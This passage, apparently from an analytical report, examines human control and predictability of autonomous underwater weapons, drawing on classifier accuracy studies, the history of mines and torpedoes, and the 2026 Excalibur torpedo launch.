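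| Hospital ship decoy | Respond to warship signals coming from a hospital ship | An enemy is trying to provoke a mistaken attack |

In the pirate scenario, the commander has to confirm who the pirates are and order lethal force before the vehicle uses it. The decoy scenario has two versions. In one, vehicles react immediately to the signals and attack the hospital ship. In the other, the vehicle checks the ship's identity and doesn't attack, because it lacks the human authorisation it needs for lethal force. It reports the threat and looks for the real enemy.

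The comparison illustrates the value of the extra checks, but it doesn't measure how well they would work at sea or how often a real vehicle would identify the ship correctly. The two versions end differently because the researchers wrote the checks into one and left them out of the other.

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can maintain control at long range and over long periods through well-defined orders and secure data. Their evidence, which comes from simulation, supports a narrower claim. They ran a simulated eight-phase version of the sailor mission in two programming languages, with a person taking part, and laid out all four missions in a simulator. They still wanted fuller demonstrations of every mission, automatic tests of every branch, precise coding of the stopping conditions, and experiments at sea. A project flyer, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control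 of Unmanned Systems*, also describes tests and simulations that were building towards field experiments. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2021) continued with work on repeatable mission evaluation. The project's web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, presents simulation playback as the demonstration of the project's principles.

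Although the project began as research on undersea weapons, all four scenarios concern ships, boats or people at the surface, so they reveal little about sonar classification or navigation after hours without GPS. This is a serious gap because the method checks the orders, while the vehicle's sensors determine whether they apply. An order not to attack hospital ships can pass every logical test and still fail if the vehicle mistakes a hospital ship for a warship. Brutzman and colleagues reject machine learning for following the rules of engagement but think it could help with identification, where this error would arise.

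The method can still remove contradictory orders before launch, and it gives the commander a mission short and plain enough to read. It would also let a human authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance, though people disagree about whether authorising it in advance amounts to human control.

### Necessity and choice

A vehicle that is out of contact has to make a decision itself only if waiting until the next contact would cause harm. Steering and avoiding obstacles clearly meet this condition. So do estimating position, managing energy and responding to serious faults, because the vehicle could be lost if these were delayed. People still set the limits within which the software makes these decisions, such as the size of the energy reserve.

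Replanning is only partly necessary. A vehicle that can't finish its mission has to do something, but it could go home. Letting it pick new search areas, reorder its goals or continue after a missed contact is a choice, made because going home would waste much of the mission. Classification is necessary only when the next action depends on the label, as when the vehicle has to keep clear of an approaching ship.

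Firing is also a choice in most cases. A vehicle that holds fire until the next contact may lose its target, and a commander may find that unacceptable, but losing contact does not force the vehicle to attack. Self-defence is a weaker reason to fire than it would be for a submarine, because the vehicle has no crew aboard to put at risk by waiting. The argument for immediate force is stronger if the vehicle is protecting people nearby, although even then someone chose to give it that job in a place where they might not be able to communicate with it.

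## How far the vehicle's next action can be predicted

A commander who sends an armed vehicle out of contact must decide in advance whether its likely actions are acceptable, because nobody can correct it until contact returns. That decision depends on how well an operator can predict what the vehicle will do in the circumstances it meets.

### Predictability, reliability and understandability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as well as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A minehunting vehicle that finds 90% of the practice mines in trials and then 90% of the real ones at sea is technically predictable, but its operator may still not know where it will be at noon or which mines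 it will miss.

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes a related distinction. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing the process by which a system works, and in the broad sense it means knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel landmine is predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. But the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when.

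Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended. Wallach (2016) writes in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that reliability and similar engineering terms have traditionally been the standard for judging weapons. A landmine that always explodes under the right weight would meet that standard. An unreliable system can also be predictable, because people may be able to foresee a failure, as Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), who compiled definitions for an expert panel with Canadian defence funding, point out in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*. If a vehicle's camera always floods below 200 metres, for example, the operator can plan around it.

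Reliability also depends on the task and the user, as *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues. A hundred successful surveys by the manufacturer's engineers would be weak evidence that a naval crew could rely on the same vehicle to hunt submarines.

Understandability is how well people can follow the reasons for what a system does. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argues that users who don't understand a system well enough are less able to predict what it will do. This seems right for situations that nobody has met before. An operator with long experience of a vehicle can often guess what it will do without knowing why, but only in conditions like those they have already seen. Understanding isn't enough for prediction, though. A landmine is very easy to understand, but its user can't predict who will set it off or when.

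### Surprises from a deterministic vehicle

Software is deterministic if the same inputs always lead to the same action. One can write this as

next action = f(everything the vehicle has sensed so far)

where f stands for the software. An operator may have an exact copy of f on a laptop and still be unable to work out what the vehicle is doing, because the copy needs the vehicle's sensor readings and the operator doesn't have them.

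Small differences in these readings can have large effects wherever the software contains a threshold. Suppose a vehicle has to choose a second search area when it finishes the first. If its battery will last at least 14 more hours, it searches the adjacent area, and otherwise it leaves for an area 40 nautical miles nearer home. Early in the mission, a trawler crosses its path, and the vehicle spends 15 minutes going round it. It finishes the first area with 13 hours and 50 minutes of battery instead of 14 hours and 5 minutes, so it heads for the area nearer home. At 4 knots, it is 40 nautical miles away ten hours later. The software has worked as intended, but the operator, who does not know about the trawler, would look for the vehicle in the wrong place.

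Two identical vehicles launched an hour apart could act differently. The ICRC holds that even rule-based systems are not predictable in the broad sense, because their design and tasks are complex and they interact with a changing environment.

### Twenty-four hours of silence

A vehicle's position gives a simple measure of how much its freedom matters. Suppose a vehicle travels at 4 knots over the ground and stays silent for 24 hours, covering 96 nautical miles, and its navigation drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled. The drift figure is illustrative, and a vehicle would need good measurements of its speed over the seabed to achieve it.

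If the vehicle keeps to its plan, it will be within 0.005 × 96 = 0.48 nautical miles of its expected position. If it is allowed to choose its own route, it can be anywhere within 96 nautical miles of its last contact, an area of π × 96², or about 29,000 square nautical miles.

| Time since last contact | Possible area if it keeps to its plan (square nautical miles) | Possible area if it chooses its route (square nautical miles) |
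|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 50 |
| 6 hours | 0.05 | 1,800 |
| 12 hours | 0.2 | 7,200 |
| 24 hours | 0.7 | 29,000 |

With 0.5% drift, a vehicle free to choose its route could be anywhere in an area 40,000 times larger than if its route were fixed, however long contact is lost. The difference remains large even with much worse navigation. An unmeasured current of 0.2 metres a second would carry the vehicle 9.3 nautical miles off course in 24 hours. A circle of that radius covers about 270 square nautical miles, less than a hundredth of the 29,000 the vehicle could reach by choosing its own route. Most of the operator's uncertainty therefore comes from the vehicle's freedom to replan, and a better navigation system would do little to reduce it.

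The 96-mile circle is a worst case. It doesn't account for coasts or shallow water, and it includes places no sensible plan would lead to. An operator who knew the vehicle's goals and the weights in its planning software could rule out much of it. This becomes harder if the weights change with conditions during the mission, as Xu and colleagues recommend, because the operator would then need to know those conditions too.

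The size of the area matters because planners have to check it before launch. If the vehicle can hear ships up to 2 miles away, a fixed 96-mile route puts about 400 square miles of sea within its hearing range, and planners can look up the ferry routes and fishing grounds there. A vehicle that is allowed to go anywhere will cover no more sea than that in a day, but planners would have to check about 30,000 square miles to include everywhere it might go.

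The number of possible histories also multiplies with each choice of task. The Naval Postgraduate School's eight-phase missions have 6,561 combinations, while a vehicle that picks one of three options every hour for 24 hours has 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, possible histories. Many would end in much the same way, but nobody could review them one by one.

### Unfamiliar sounds

Once a vehicle is permitted to attack, the labels it gives to sounds matter more than its exact position. Published tests give some idea of how often such labels are wrong, but they mostly use merchant ships. A navy's classifiers may do better because navies have private recordings, or worse because they also have to recognise vessels that try to be quiet.

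Many published accuracy scores for software that classifies ships from recordings are too high, as Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) show in *UniqueShip*. Researchers usually split their recordings at random into a training set and a test set, so the same ship often appears in both, and the software can score well by memorising individual ships. Hashemi and colleagues took two popular collections, DeepShip and VTUAD, and split them again so that no ship was in both sets. Their neural network's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on DeepShip and from 89% to 42% on VTUAD. The network only had to tell cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs apart, plus background noise in VTUAD. The fall on VTUAD may be larger partly because the version they used contains fewer than 100 ships and only five tankers.

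They also built a much larger collection from recordings made near Vancouver between 2016 and 2023. On a balanced subset of 3,175 ships, their best network correctly labelled 66.5% of recordings from ships that were not in its training data. Doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would take more than nine further doublings, or well over a million ships. More recordings of the same kind are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

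An operator who knew the 66.5% figure could expect about seven wrong labels in every 20 recordings but couldn't tell which recordings would be mislabelled. Such a classifier would be technically predictable but operationally unpredictable. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) uses the title phrase for failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate.

The errors also tend to cluster on particular ships. Hashemi and colleagues found that a vessel's characteristics predicted far better than its distance from the hydrophone whether the network would classify it correctly. If the network misclassifies a ferry on one crossing, it will probably do so on the next.

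Classifiers also lose accuracy when they are tested on recordings from another sea. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on DeepShip and tested them, without retraining, on passenger ships from ShipsEar, a Spanish collection. The accuracy of standard networks fell from 92–96% on DeepShip to 53–70% on the Spanish recordings. The best model, which they adapted from software for human speech, fell from 99% to 80% on five-second clips, but it correctly labelled 29 of 30 full-length recordings (97%).

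That last result is encouraging, and it suggests that a vehicle should listen for longer before it labels a contact. But the test used only 30 recordings, all of passenger ships, so it can't measure how often the software gives the target's label to something else, which is what a commander would most want to know. Huang and colleagues also don't say whether they kept each ship's clips together when they divided DeepShip. If they didn't, the software may have memorised individual ships, which would inflate the 99%.

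Libraries of known sounds go out of date as well. In *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues (2025) imitated real use by training on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and testing on later ones. Almost 60% of the later samples came from ships that were new to the software, and a conventional model labelled 54% of the samples correctly. They then used the sound features this model had learned from DeepShip to sort the Spanish recordings into five classes. It scored 21%, about the same as giving every recording the same label. Hummel and colleagues propose learning from unlabelled recordings instead, which they report works better on new data.

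UNIDIR gives the example of Captor, a US torpedo that waits on a tether until a passing sound matches one of its stored signatures. Nobody updates the signatures after Captor goes into the water. If an enemy submarine gets a new propeller, or a neutral country buys submarines that sound like the target, the stored signatures will be wrong until someone recovers the weapon. A vehicle's stored data can become outdated in the same way during a long silent patrol.

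Learned software is also harder to reason about than a written rule. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in a modern model's output. A trained network is usually still deterministic, and differs from ordinary software mainly in that people can't read its rule. In the battery example, a programmer could find the 14-hour threshold and test values on either side of it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers a weapon that attacks whatever an opaque recognition system identifies as a threat. It concludes that such a weapon could make mistaken attacks that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

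Developers normally stop training a model before they put it to use, but the ICRC notes that some models keep learning during use. In that case f changes during the mission, and the copy on the operator's laptop no longer matches the software in the vehicle.

### Interference and other machines

An enemy will often try to mislead the vehicle. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign caused image-recognition software to read it as a speed-limit sign, and it expects such deception to be a much worse problem in war than on city streets. Under water, an enemy might use one ship to play a recording of another ship's sound, or send the vehicle false acoustic messages. UNIDIR asks how anyone would know that a system out of contact was working as intended and free of interference. In most cases no one would know until the vehicle reported, and even then it might report that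 all was well because its sensor readings were false.

Other autonomous systems make a vehicle's next action harder to predict because each machine responds to the other's actions. For example, a vehicle that follows any unknown vehicle it hears might meet one that retreats from anything behind it. Both rules are simple, but together they could take the two vehicles far from their planned routes, until one runs low on power. If the other vehicle belongs to an enemy, its rules are also secret.

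Navies have wanted machines for such encounters for some time. UNIDIR describes Sea Hunter, a US project for an unmanned surface vessel that would trail quiet submarines for months. The project's requirements included "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary". The ICRC is particularly concerned about swarms, in which interactions between many machines can produce behaviour that nobody designed. These warnings are based on reasoning about how such systems interact, and much less test evidence has been published for them than for the errors of sound classifiers.

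### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Limiting what a vehicle can do makes it more predictable. The ICRC recommends limits on task, area, time and environment. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older weapons that shoot down incoming shells are fairly easy to judge. The user knows roughly where the weapon will apply force, stands close enough to notice changes and switch it off, and can understand what will trigger it. Planners can give an underwater vehicle a known area and a simple target, but no user can switch it off once it is out of contact.

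A survey that the ICRC cites found 49 systems that met its definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC says that a person supervises almost all such weapons in real time, and that most of them don't move around. Experience with them therefore shows how limits work when combined with supervision, but gives much less guidance on how limits work without it.

An area limit is probably the most useful single measure. If planners restrict the vehicle to a box with sides of 10 nautical miles, the area where it could be after a day without contact falls from 29,000 square nautical miles to 100. Half a mile of drift would expand that area to about 120, but planners can allow for this by making the box a little smaller.

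Predictability also depends on where the vehicle operates. The ICRC regards the undersea environment as generally less complex than land, which makes its effects on a vehicle easier to predict. UNIDIR is wary of calling the sea "uncluttered", because the waters navies care about most, such as the Red Sea and those around disputed islands, are often crowded or contested. The two views are compatible, since open water has few obstacles to navigation but a busy strait contains many ships that a classifier might mislabel.

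A time limit reduces the number of such ships that the vehicle meets. If civilian ships enter the box at random at a rate r, and the software wrongly labels a fraction q of them as targets, the chance of at least one wrong label in a time t is

1 − e^(−rqt)

Assuming two ships a day and a 5% error rate, the chance that the software mislabels at least one ship is 2.5% over 6 hours, 9.5% over 24 hours and 95% over 30 days. The formula treats each crossing as independent, which is doubtful because errors cluster. If the same two ferries cross every day, the software may label them correctly all month or mislabel one on the first morning.

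Limits on target type are less dependable, because the vehicle has to apply them with the same classifier that causes the errors. An order to attack only one class of submarine in practice covers everything the software labels as that class. Planners can improve on this by adding a condition that a simple sensor can check, such as a minimum depth for the source of the sound. This would exclude surface ships if the vehicle could measure that depth well, but it wouldn't separate an enemy's submarines from anyone else's.

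The area where the vehicle could be grows with the square of the time since the last contact, so scheduling contact every 6 hours instead of every 24 reduces the area to a sixteenth, but also gives an enemy more chances to detect the vehicle. Setting a meeting place also reduces the area, even without any messages on the way. A vehicle that must return to its starting point after 24 hours can't go more than 48 miles away, which limits it to a quarter of the original circle.

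Testing and simulation before launch can reveal many surprises, but not all. The ICRC notes that testers can't try every input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. For self-driving cars, it says, finding the rare dangerous cases may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving. An underwater vehicle travelling continuously at 4 knots would need about 15 years to cover one million kilometres. Simulation is faster, but its designers can include only the critical situations they already know about. Xu and colleagues add that models of how water acts on a vehicle depend on its shape and the local conditions, so a simulation that suits one vehicle in one place may not suit another. Software that continues to learn is even harder to test. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) says that nobody can test it exhaustively, and cites a US study that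 found conventional testing inadequate for such software.

A separate program can also enforce the limits. It might only lock the weapon after a set time or when the vehicle's estimated position leaves the permitted area. Such a program is far simpler than a planner, so people can test it much more thoroughly, and it works the same way whatever the planner does. The ICRC describes similar fail-safes that deactivate a system when it malfunctions or meets unknown surroundings, but warns that a sudden stop can itself be dangerous, as with a car on a motorway. This danger is smaller for an underwater weapon, because the vehicle can usually lock its weapons and keep moving. But the program still depends on the vehicle's sensors, so an enemy who can shift the position estimate can also shift the area in which the weapon stays unlocked.

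### Whether knowing the bounds is enough

Commanders might not need to predict each of the vehicle's actions if they know the limits within which all of them will fall. A gunner, for example, knows the area where shells will land but not exactly where each one will land. UNIDIR notes that navies historically had to give their commanders a high degree of autonomy because communication at sea was limited.

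According to *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes, and people can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. The text also raises the question of what "predictability" would require, which is a fair question, particularly for anyone who wants a treaty to ban unpredictable weapons. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a summary of Holland Michel's 2020 study, lists standard measures of predictability among the things he thought people still needed to develop.

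For most of what a vehicle does, the operator needs to know only the bounds on its actions. When it is photographing the seabed inside an empty box, for example, the operator does not need to know which corner it will photograph first, because any order is acceptable.

Force is different because some acts within the bounds may be unacceptable. A sea mine stays where someone put it, and its rule may be as simple as exploding when a large metal hull passes. But knowing the rule perfectly doesn't help the people who laid the mine predict whether it will hit an enemy warship, a neutral tanker or a hospital ship, all of which are within the bounds. The gunner's case is easier because the shells land within a minute or so, while the gunner's information about the area is still fresh.

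The captain is also a poor comparison for the vehicle's software, because a captain who meets a ship that the orders did not anticipate can consider what the orders were for and hold fire. Software can hold fire only if someone programmed it with a rule that covers the case or programmed it to do nothing when the case is unclear.

Bounds are therefore enough for an attack only if everything the vehicle might attack within them is a lawful and intended target. This depends mainly on which ships will be there, so the commander has to predict the movements of other people's ships as well as the weapon's behaviour. A commander could make that prediction with some confidence for a small area over six hours, with good intelligence and no known civilian traffic. Over a month it would be little better than a guess, even if the political situation stayed the same.

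## Underwater weapons from mines to armed unmanned vehicles

For more than a century, navies have accepted not knowing exactly what a weapon will hit, because a sea mine attacks whatever sets it off and nobody can recall it. People have more control over a torpedo, at least until launch. An armed unmanned vehicle could combine the endurance of a mine with the mobility of a torpedo. In September 2026, Britain and the United States launched a torpedo from such a vehicle.

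### Contact mines

A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it. In the moored version, a cable ties a buoyant case to an anchor and holds it at a set depth. The people who lay the mine choose the place, the time and the depth, and the depth acts as a crude filter on targets. A fishing boat that draws 2 metres will pass safely over a mine 5 metres down, but a ship that draws 8 metres may hit it, whether it is a destroyer or a loaded tanker.

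UNIDIR points out that once a mine is active, nobody controls which vessel sets it off or when, so the last chance to intervene is before activation. The mine's owners can still send a minesweeper to clear it, but that takes time and doesn't help a ship that is already close.

Ritchey, a US submarine officer, notes that some mines can be detonated remotely. If a mine explodes under a passing ship only when a person on shore sends the signal, it has a human in the loop.

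The crew of a neutral ship may know exactly how a contact mine is triggered and still be unable to avoid it, because the locations of mines are usually kept secret in wartime.

A free-floating mine also moves, drifting 1 nautical mile an hour, or 24 a day, in a one-knot current. Rules from 1907 require such mines to disable themselves within an hour. Ritchey writes that navies can usually narrow down where drifting mines have gone by studying currents, tides and the pattern in which the enemy laid them. This limits the uncertainty about a mine's location, but the uncertainty grows for as long as the mine stays active.

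### Homing torpedoes

A homing torpedo finds its target by sound, either by listening for the target's noise or by sending out pulses and listening for echoes. The crew of the launching submarine choose a target, estimate where it is going and fire. The torpedo runs towards the expected position, searches with its own sonar and steers into what it finds.

As with the AMRAAM missile, a person is in the loop for the decision to attack with a torpedo, but cannot intervene after launch if the torpedo has no guidance wire.

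A lot can happen after that with the Mk 48, the main heavyweight torpedo of US submarines. New Atlas' *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* gives it a speed of up to 55 knots and a range of up to 32 nautical miles. At top speed, it would take 35 minutes to cover the full range, and a ship moving at 15 knots would travel almost 9 nautical miles in that time. At long range, the torpedo may therefore have to search a large area, and if other ships are there, the crew have a weaker claim to have selected the one it hits. Their claim is strong if the target is close and no other ships are nearby.

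The U.S. Navy describes the Mk 48 as a digital weapon that it keeps improving through software upgrades. The Navy does not publish the details that matter most for control, such as how the torpedo selects between two nearby ships or how closely a sound must match the expected sound. An upgrade could change these details without changing the torpedo's appearance.

### Wire-guided torpedoes

The Mk 48 can also trail a guidance wire, and the British Spearfish torpedo has a fibre-optic link to its submarine, according to the Royal Navy (2024). Through the wire, the crew can correct the torpedo's course using the submarine's larger sonar, direct it to a different target or order it to stop. If they do nothing, it attacks. The crew are therefore on the loop after launch and can intervene until just before impact.

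If a torpedo's guidance wire breaks, the crew are out of the loop for the rest of the run, even though the torpedo, its target and its software have not changed. The designers must decide in advance whether the torpedo will then search and home by itself, hold its last ordered course or shut down.

If a torpedo's guidance wire carries a steady signal, the torpedo's software can distinguish a broken wire from a crew that has sent no orders. Designers can then let the attack continue when the crew are silent and stop it when the wire fails. An acoustic link is much less reliable for making this distinction because its signal drops out so often under water.

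NavWeaps' *18" (45 cm) Torpedoes* describes a British torpedo that depended heavily on data from the submarine but tended to dip during launch and snap its guidance wires. When it entered service trials in 1973, it worked as intended only about 40% of the time. It failed its provisional acceptance trials in 1979, but the Royal Navy still issued it to the fleet from 1980.

That torpedo could run for 21 kilometres at 35 knots, which takes about 19 minutes. The crew could have intervened for almost all of that time if the wire stayed intact, but not at all if it snapped at launch. The 40% figure covers every kind of fault, so it doesn't show how often the wire was the cause. Still, the term "supervised weapon" described how the torpedo was designed to work, which may quite often have differed from what happened at sea.

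### Captor

The Mark 60 Captor, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is a moored US anti-submarine weapon. People choose where to moor it and which sound signatures it stores. When it later detects a matching sound, it releases a torpedo that searches for the target. The stored signatures can go out of date while the weapon is moored.

UNIDIR notes that nobody is in the loop at the moment of attack. Nobody can intervene once the weapon becomes active, which may be long before any submarine arrives.

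Captor automates two decisions that a submarine's crew would otherwise make or supervise. It classifies a sound as coming from a target, and the torpedo then selects which object in the water to steer towards. If a second submarine were close to the one that triggered the release, the torpedo could in principle steer towards it instead.

Captor reaches farther than a contact mine and is much more selective. Any hull deep enough to touch a contact mine can set it off, while Captor is supposed to ignore anything without a listed signature. UNIDIR wrote in 2015 that acoustic signatures already made it possible to tell enemy warships from protected vessels on the high seas with a high degree of certainty, but it was less sure about crowded waters. The later tests by Hashemi and Hummel give reason for caution even in open water, although they used civilian ships and software unlike Captor's.

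The signatures are secret because an enemy who knew them could alter its submarines or imitate someone else's. Outsiders also don't know how close a match Captor required, which matters as much as the list of signatures.

The rules that seem to apply to Captor depend on whether it is called a mine or a torpedo. It looks like a mine because it is moored, and the US directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. But it also fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

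### The step to armed vehicles

Ritchey argued in 2008 that a torpedo differs from other unmanned underwater vehicles in its short endurance and limited flexibility, and that these limits came mostly from how navies chose to use torpedoes. A simple armed vehicle might need only a torpedo, a propulsion module for extra range and a basic communications package.

He also thought such a vehicle would need little intelligence. For many missions, it would only have to reach a port or strait and launch a missile, whose own seeker would find the target. Even a crude vehicle with a timer could therefore attack with nobody in the loop. An observer on a trawler or ashore could guide more complex attacks.

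Ritchey expected the threat to come mainly from countries outside NATO. He wrote that Western navies depended on close command and control, worried about the safety of arming unmanned vehicles and faced legal complications. His essay warns of American vulnerability, and in his civilian career he worked for Raytheon on a combat control system for US submarines, so he had some reason to stress what adversaries might do. The US Navy itself became interested in autonomous undersea weapons about a decade later.

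### The CLAWS project

Digital Trends' *U.S. Navy's robot submarines could carry out autonomous attacks* describes CLAWS, a project of the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research agency. The article's account of the budget documents follows an earlier report by New Scientist. In 2018 the Navy asked for money to improve the "autonomy and survivability" of large and extra-large underwater vehicles, a goal that need not involve weapons. Budget papers for 2021 linked CLAWS to "kinetic effects", a military term for physical damage, usually by weapons.

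CLAWS was to be a set of sensors and algorithms for a robot submarine rather than a new vehicle. Digital Trends reported funding of $26 million in one year and $23 million in the next, and a possible deployment as early as June 2022. New Scientist suggested that the Navy might install it on Orca. From that suggestion, Digital Trends imagined vehicles that "find and sink" targets during missions of up to 90 days.

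The budget language supports only the much weaker conclusion that the Navy wants software to help with weapons. "Kinetic effects" could mean that the software finds and reports a target, aims after a person has approved the attack, or does everything itself. The phrase therefore doesn't establish what a person would decide or when they could last intervene.

No torpedo-armed Orca had been announced by the end of June 2022. In 2024 the Navy was still planning for Orca to lay Hammerhead mines, and a May 2026 survey of US vehicles, *Obstacles remain regarding broader use of UUVs by U.S. military* (Camargos Pereira, 2026), lists mine laying, reconnaissance, seabed warfare and delivering payloads among Orca's jobs. Stronger evidence comes from the British government, which claims that neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before September 2026. If that is correct,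 CLAWS had not reached a torpedo launch at sea by then. Some of its software may have gone into other programmes, which would be hard to see from outside.

Orca can take part in an attack without CLAWS by laying a Hammerhead. It would carry the moored torpedo over a long distance, but the weapon would then stay where it was laid.

### The torpedo launch from XV Excalibur

The first launch took place in Scotland on 13 September 2026. Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, reports the US Navy's statement that XV Excalibur, an experimental Royal Navy vehicle, fired an exercise Mk 48 torpedo at a British underwater test range. The UK government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* calls this a "historic live firing". Because the torpedo was for exercises rather than combat, "live" here means that the vehicle fired a real torpedo.

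Excalibur is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. It has no torpedo tubes, so engineers hung the 3,700-pound torpedo under its hull, as TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* (2026) explains. The project, called Broadsword, took seven months from approval to launch. It was meant to show that an American torpedo and a British vehicle could work together mechanically, electrically and in software.

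The trial's public accounts give little detail about human control. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026) reports that the torpedo was "fired remotely", which suggests that a person elsewhere sent the command. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that Excalibur carried a special management system to fire and control the torpedo. Such a system could carry out a person's order or run a programmed sequence. These two reports, and those by Allison and Naval Today, do not say who authorised the shot or what link carried the order.

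A remote command would put a human in the loop for this launch. Even a slow acoustic modem could have delivered such a short order, and a test range could have a support boat, buoy or cable close by. An operational vehicle on covert patrol would have none of this help.

The Mk 48 can use a guidance wire, but the accounts don't establish whether this torpedo did. If it did, the wire would have led back to Excalibur, so an operator ashore would have needed two working links to stop the torpedo, one to the vehicle and one from the vehicle to the torpedo. If only the first link failed, the operator could no longer intervene, even with the wire intact, and only the vehicle's software could redirect or stop the torpedo.

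Reports differ on basic details. The Maritime Executive identifies the torpedo as a Mod 7, the latest version, while Shephard Media identifies it as a Mod 4. The version has little bearing on who controlled the shot, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on a single phrase such as "fired remotely".

In the summer of 2025, operators in Australia had already controlled the Royal Navy's Excalibur in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. The Royal Navy (2025) also reports communicating with the vehicle while it was submerged. The Maritime Executive notes that it is unclear what technology the operators used or how the vehicle and the control centre shared a picture of the situation. While the vehicle was submerged, a mast, buoy, cable or acoustic modem must have carried the last part of the link. The demonstration is good evidence that a distant operator can send Excalibur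 orders under suitable conditions, but much weaker evidence that the operator would see enough to judge a target.

Excalibur also carries an atomic clock, which The Maritime Executive says allows accurate navigation over much longer periods and suits the vehicle to long covert missions. The clock would help the vehicle stay within an area that a commander had set, but would not help it identify what was there.

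Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence think tank, called the launch "noteworthy" in an AFP report published by Gulf News as *US torpedo test-fired from UK sea drone for first time*. He thought it illustrated roles for uncrewed systems beyond surveillance. That seems right for carrying and releasing a weapon, but a combat attack would also require someone or something to find the target, identify it and decide to fire. None of the accounts describes Excalibur doing these things.

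### CUTLASS and trust in the machine

The planned follow-up, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL. According to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), it will cover payload integration, command and control, and "tactical employment scenarios". The next phase will therefore include how people would direct an armed vehicle in combat, which Broadsword apparently did not settle. It is too early to classify CUTLASS as having a human in, on or out of the loop.

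Official statements about these vehicles often concern trust. The UK government describes the project that produced Excalibur as a way to build trust in autonomy and to test military payloads. Camargos Pereira quotes Captain James Clark, who commands a US naval special warfare task force, as saying that the "human is going to tell the machine" what to do and how to do it. This could mean that a human stays in the loop, but it could also describe a Captor, which people tell what to attack by loading target signatures and which then attacks without further human involvement. An outsider would most like to know which arrangement navies have in mind for long silent patrols.

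### Chinese, Ukrainian and Russian vehicles

For three other armed vehicles, the main claims come from the countries that built or used them.

Reports in 2021 described a Chinese test in which an unmanned underwater vehicle attacked a dummy submarine. If the vehicle found and attacked the dummy by itself, nobody was in the loop when it fired. But a dummy is a much easier target than a real submarine among other traffic if the experimenters already know its sound and rough position. A successful attack on such a dummy would show that the sequence of steps can work, but would give little indication of how often the vehicle would pick the wrong vessel.

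In December 2025 Ukraine claimed that an underwater vehicle had struck a Russian submarine at Novorossiysk, a naval base on the Black Sea. Russia denied any damage. The category of human control would depend on how the vehicle found its target. If people sent it to a submarine at a known berth, they chose the target before launch, even if nobody could contact the vehicle afterwards. If it entered the harbour with orders to hit any submarine, the vehicle made the final choice itself. Outdated information is much less of a problem when a submarine is tied to a pier, because it is likely to be in the same place an hour later.

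Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, sometimes called a nuclear torpedo. Most of what outsiders know about its performance comes from Russian officials. If its target is a city or port, people choose fixed coordinates in advance, so its software does not need to recognise anything. The main concern is then whether anyone could recall it during a long journey if the war ended or the leaders who ordered the attack changed their minds. If nobody could, people would be out of the loop for hours even though they had chosen the target.

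### Mobility, duration and breadth of target

The weapons differ in how far they move, how long they remain able to attack and how many kinds of vessel can trigger them:

| Weapon | Mobility | Duration | Breadth of target | Last chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | None | Until it fails or someone clears it | Any hull deep enough to touch it | When it becomes active |
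| Homing torpedo | Fast, over a limited range | Minutes | Vessels its sonar detects near the expected position | Launch |
| Wire-guided torpedo | The same | Minutes | The same, subject to the crew's orders | Just before impact, or when the wire breaks |
| Captor | None until release | As long as it stays active | Vessels that match a stored signature | When it becomes active |
| Excalibur with a Mk 48 | A long-range vehicle and a fast torpedo | Not public | Not public | Not public |

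Ritchey thought armed vehicles would affect an enemy much as mines do, by making an area of sea too dangerous to use. But he pointed out that navies planning against mines assume the mines stay in one place. He thought this assumption was already weakening in 2008, since some mines could travel a modest distance before settling.

Mobility is the most obvious difference between an armed vehicle and Captor, but it adds less to the number of ships a weapon meets than one might expect. If ships are spread evenly over the sea and travel in random directions, the expected number that come within range is roughly

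N = 2R × v × d × t

where R is the range at which the weapon can detect a ship, v is the average speed of the ships relative to the weapon, d is the number of ships per square nautical mile and t is time. Suppose that R is 1 nautical mile, ships travel at 12 knots and there is one for every 1,000 square nautical miles. A moored weapon would meet about 17.3 ships in 30 days. A vehicle wandering at 4 knots would meet about 17.8, or only 3% more, because the ships do most of the moving. A torpedo running at 50 knots for 12 minutes would meet about 0.02.

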